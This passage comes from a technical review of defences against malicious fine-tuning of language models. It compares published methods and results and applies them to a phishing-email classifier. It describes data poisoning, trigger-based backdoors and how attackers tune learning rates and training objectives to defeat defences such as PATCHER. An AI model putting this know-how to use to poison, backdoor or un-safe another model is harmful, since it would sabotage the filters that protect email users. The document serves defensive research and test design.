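| Fine-tuning data | No defence | SafeInstr | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 64.0% | 44.3% | 27.3% |
| 100 harmless examples, mostly lists | 69.7% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| 52,000 ordinary Alpaca examples | 32.3% | 21.7% | 3.7% |

Mixing in safe examples seems to work much better on ordinary data than on hostile data, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the number of safe examples differed. SafeInstr's share was 10% for the small hostile sets, or about 10 examples, and 3% for Alpaca, or about 1,560. More safe examples might have helped against the hostile data. The harmless lists did slightly more damage than openly harmful answers, so someone who screens data by reading it could miss damaging examples.

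For a phishing filter, the good examples would be correctly labelled emails. These should protect the filter's verdicts on ordinary emails, but like other clean data, they could also strengthen a backdoor.

ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, tested a defence that rewrites the fine-tuning examples. Their dataset had 54,928 questions and answers about malware, phishing and other attacks. Fine-tuning on the original examples raised Mistral 7B's failure rate on prompt injection tests from 9.1% to 68.7%, a concern for anyone who trains a phishing detector on similar material. When they added warnings, legal limits and defensive context to each example before fine-tuning, the rate was 6.3%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

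The method doesn't transfer directly to a classifier, because a warning added to the answer would be text outside the allowed labels. The equivalent would be correcting false labels, but a provider who could recognise those would hardly need another defence.

### Limiting how many answers may get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, change the training itself. The provider keeps a set of requests xᵢ with wanted answers yᵢ and measures how much less probable each answer has become. If p₀ is the model's probability before fine-tuning and p is its current one, the loss on example i is

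dᵢ = log p₀(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Training then reduces the ordinary fine-tuning loss subject to a limit, called a chance constraint:

share of examples with dᵢ > τ must be at most α

With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at most 5% of the saved answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. A limit on the average loss would be easier to satisfy but could miss a large loss on a single answer. If 99 answers out of 100 stay the same and one falls to less than a hundredth of its former probability (d = 5), the average d is only 0.05.

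A share changes in jumps, so it gives the trainer no gradient to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a stricter condition that changes smoothly enough to train on:

average of max(1 + β(dᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α

With β = 10, their setting in the main experiments, the expression inside the average becomes max(10dᵢ, 0). The condition is then simply

average of max(dᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This guarantees the original limit, because if more than 5% of the losses exceeded 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. But it is again a limit on an average, and the gradient gives a slightly worse answer the same weight as a ruined one. In these experiments, the method therefore differs from an ordinary average limit mainly because it is very tight and does not let gains on some answers offset losses on others.

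At each step, the trainer calculates the ordinary update and checks whether it would break the limit. If g is the average minus what is allowed, and L is the fine-tuning loss, the update follows the direction

−∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

When the ordinary update is acceptable, λ is 0 and the update is unchanged. Otherwise, the second term is the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate, so that one step should roughly undo any overshoot. Training can still exceed the limit because the trainer estimates g from only 10 saved examples at a time. The extra calculation doubles the time per step.

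FW-SSR and InstructReplay add penalties that hostile data can outweigh, whereas this method adjusts its correction to the changes the data would cause. It could suit a classifier well. Suppose the parcel email is in the saved set and the model gives "phishing" a probability of 0.70. A loss of 0.1 would lower that to 0.63. Because this is the probability before any restriction, a refusal and the label "legitimate" could together gain only 0.07. The limit would guard against both off-label output and false labels, at least for emails like the saved ones. If the saved set lacked the words "Handled by Dock 14", the limit would do little to stop a backdoor that depends on them.

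### A test with half the data poisoned

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe question-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of an everyday task, after replacing up to half of the examples with harmful requests and answers. The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, classifying news stories into four topics, and solving school maths problems.

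The table shows the share of 700 harmful requests that got a harmful reply after training on film reviews with half the data poisoned. SafeLoRA edits the LoRA matrices after training, while AsFT penalises changes that move away from a direction associated with safety. *Antibody* (2026) first makes the model less sensitive to harmful examples, then gives them less weight during fine-tuning.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Review accuracy, all models |
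|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned training | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% | 83–98% |
| No defence | 54.6% | 67.0% | 91.0% | 97–100% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 53.1% | 79.4% | 88–97% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% | 95–98% |
| Antibody | 27.3% | 33.0% | 47.0% | 86–100% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 53.9% | 77.6% | 96–99% |

The chance constraint kept the rate of harmful replies at about its starting level. On the smaller Qwen model, the rate stayed between 31% and 34% as the share of poisoned data rose from 5% to 50%. Without a defence, it rose from 43% to 55%.

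That starting level was poor, however. The first stage was meant to make the models safer, but it raised the share of harmful replies from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen. Models trained with Antibody gave far fewer harmful replies on both label tasks, partly because Antibody's first stage produced a safer model. The claim that the chance constraint consistently beats other defences therefore does not account for Antibody, the constraint's strongest competitor.

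On maths, the chance constraint interfered with learning. It lowered the smaller Qwen's accuracy from 63% without a defence to 27%, while reducing the share of harmful replies from 64% to 36%. With Antibody, accuracy was 38% and 52% of replies were harmful. Customers who paid for fine-tuning might not accept the chance constraint if it removes more than half the accuracy.

The label tasks are weak evidence of how well a model produces usable labels, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right label anywhere. Before any training, the smaller Qwen scored 100% on news topics, possibly because its wordy answers mentioned several topics, including the right one. A phishing filter's parser would reject or misread many such answers.

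### Simulating the attack before release

Someone who releases open weights can't limit later training, but they can try to find weights that stay safe after an attack. If A(θ) stands for the weights an attacker gets by fine-tuning θ, the defender wants a low loss on safe answers at both θ and A(θ).

The usual approach has two loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective.

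Three earlier methods differ mainly in how much of an attack they simulate. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to tolerate small shifts, but it doesn't simulate fine-tuning. Booster simulates a single step of harmful training. TAR simulates many steps, 64 in its published recipe, but it requires new simulated attacks for every outer step, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute.

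Vaccine and Booster can make a fine-tuned model more harmful than it would be with no defence. In the film-review test by Entesari and Fazlyab, the smaller Qwen gave harmful replies to 69% of requests with Vaccine and 67% with Booster, compared with 55% with no defence.

### Reusing a long attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks affordable by using each one many times. It repeats these steps 15 times:

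1. Copy the current weights θ and train the copy on harmful requests and answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract θ from the copy's weights. The difference δ, called the attack vector, records how far the attack moved every weight.
3. Train the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps, using the same δ throughout.

The loss in the third step is

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ), with α = 0.5

where L is the ordinary loss on safe answers. Half the training signal therefore comes from the model as it is and half from the model as it would be after the attack. The whole procedure takes 4,500 attack steps. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

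Suppose the filter scores "phishing" 3 points above "legitimate" for the parcel email, and the attack's weight change δ lowers that gap by 5. The filter is right at θ but wrong at θ + δ, where the gap is −2. Training could defeat an attack of this size by raising the original gap to 6, which would leave a gap of 1 after the attack, or by making the gap less sensitive to δ. Even with an original gap of 6, though, an attack that moved the weights twice as far could lower the gap to −4.

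The researchers justify the long attack with a bound on how far the gradient they use can be from the exact one. If the real attack has T_test steps and the simulated one has T_train, the relative error is at most about

η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

η is the learning rate, and the other letters are constants that describe how quickly the gradients change and how large they are. A longer simulated attack reduces the second term. Reusing δ adds an error proportional to η², which is small when η is small. The bound assumes that the defender simulated the attack with the same η the attacker uses, but attackers choose their own learning rate and number of steps, so the bound offers little reassurance against a more aggressive attacker.

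In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 51% of the time after ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than ordinary training. TAR may have done poorly because the researchers kept its training short to match the other methods.

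The size of PATCHER's advantage depends on which model judges the replies. In the main results, judged by Qwen3-Max, PATCHER cut successful attacks by 59%. When four other models judged the same experiment, the reduction was only 22% to 27%. Qwen3-Max agreed reasonably well with a person who checked some of its verdicts, but the researchers didn't report such a check for the other judges.

The simulated attack also has to resemble the real one. On one set of requests, PATCHER lowered attack success from 56% to 18% when the harmful examples came from the same collection as those in the simulation, but only from 76% to 71% when they came from the Toxic-DPO collection.

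PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training. A parallel version cut PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours but needed twice as much memory.

### The attacker chooses the learning rate

The attacker's settings matter even more than the choice of data. The table gives average attack success over the same three sets of requests.

| Attack | Learning rate | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
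|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.00001 | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| All weights | 0.00002 | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| All weights | 0.00005 | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| All weights | 0.0001 | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00001 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00005 | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.00001 | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.00005 | 73.9% | 63.3% |

With LoRA at rank 32, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time against a model with PATCHER and 1.3% of the time against one without it, because the learning rate was too low for the attack to work in either case. At five times that learning rate, the attack succeeded 61.0% of the time despite PATCHER, only 6.5 percentage points less than without it.

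An attacker with the weights can try several settings and keep the best result without risk of being noticed, so a defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack. For full fine-tuning, PATCHER reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 79.9% to 64.4%, a far smaller gain than at the learning rate it trained against. Changing the training objective also helps the attacker. With one setting of DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the attack succeeded slightly more often against PATCHER (42.1%) than against ordinary safety training (40.7%).

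The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest simulating attacks with several learning rates, optimisers and objectives. That might work, but it would take more compute, and an attacker could still look for a setting the defender had left out.

Other defences have failed for similar reasons. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with built-in defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for effective attack settings for each pairing of model and attack, and the built-in defences largely failed.

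### What carries over to a phishing filter

All these studies measure harmful replies, so they can't show whether a classifier misses phishing, and neither can the WildGuard test. A defence could score well while making off-label output more common, particularly if the safe answers it trains on are refusals. For a classifier, the saved examples should be emails with correct labels.

Protecting capable models helps against attackers who want a general assistant to comply with harmful requests, because they need a capable model, but a distributor who wants to sell a sabotaged phishing filter can start from any unprotected model. Built-in resistance would be more useful to an owner who adds a downloaded LoRA file to their own protected copy, because the attacker can't choose the base model.

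Refusals of harmful requests can stay much the same for years, but a phishing filter must keep learning because new scams appear and owners correct old mistakes. Protection strong enough to keep the filter from learning false labels might therefore keep it from learning legitimate corrections too.

### A test for classifiers

A better test would run the same attacks on a phishing classifier and count both kinds of failure. It would need at least five training sets, each with 1,000 examples:

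| Training data | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Emails answered with refusals or chat | Whether the model stops giving labels |
| Phishing emails labelled "legitimate" | Whether it gives false labels in general |
| The same, but only with a trigger line, plus correctly labelled emails without it | Whether it learns a backdoor |
| General instructions with ordinary answers | Whether harmless data damages the format |
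| Correctly labelled emails | How much any retraining changes the results |

The researchers would train on each set at several learning rates, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They would do this first without a defence and then with each defence in turn, and report the strongest attack against each defence. They would test screening and the chance constraint in the cases where a provider runs the training, and PATCHER in the cases where the attacker runs it.

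They would test each version on new emails and record its off-label rate, false-label rate and label mass, counting all spellings of each label.

Each test should include phishing and legitimate emails, with separate results for the two. The backdoor test should also include copies of the same emails with and without the trigger. A thousand emails of each kind would be enough to measure a failure rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points.

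Running every version with and without constrained decoding would show what the attack damaged. Suppose that after an attack, a filter without constrained decoding labels 400 of 1,000 phishing emails "phishing" and 100 "legitimate", and refuses to answer for the other 500. Its off-label rate is 50% and its false-label rate is 10%. With constrained decoding that always takes the most probable permitted token, the 500 valid answers stay the same and the refusals become labels. If 450 of them become "phishing", the false-label rate rises only to 15%, so the attack mostly damaged the filter's ability to answer in the required format. If only 100 do, the false-label rate rises to 50%, and constrained decoding has hidden the failure by replacing visible refusals with wrong labels.

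The test wouldn't need much computing time. At the speed Entesari and Fazlyab measured for the smaller Qwen without a defence, 2,000 training steps take under five minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Five training sets, five learning rates and three random seeds make 75 runs, or about six hours of training for each combination of defence and fine-tuning method. Long emails, larger models and the defences themselves would add to that time, but the experiment would still be small by current standards.
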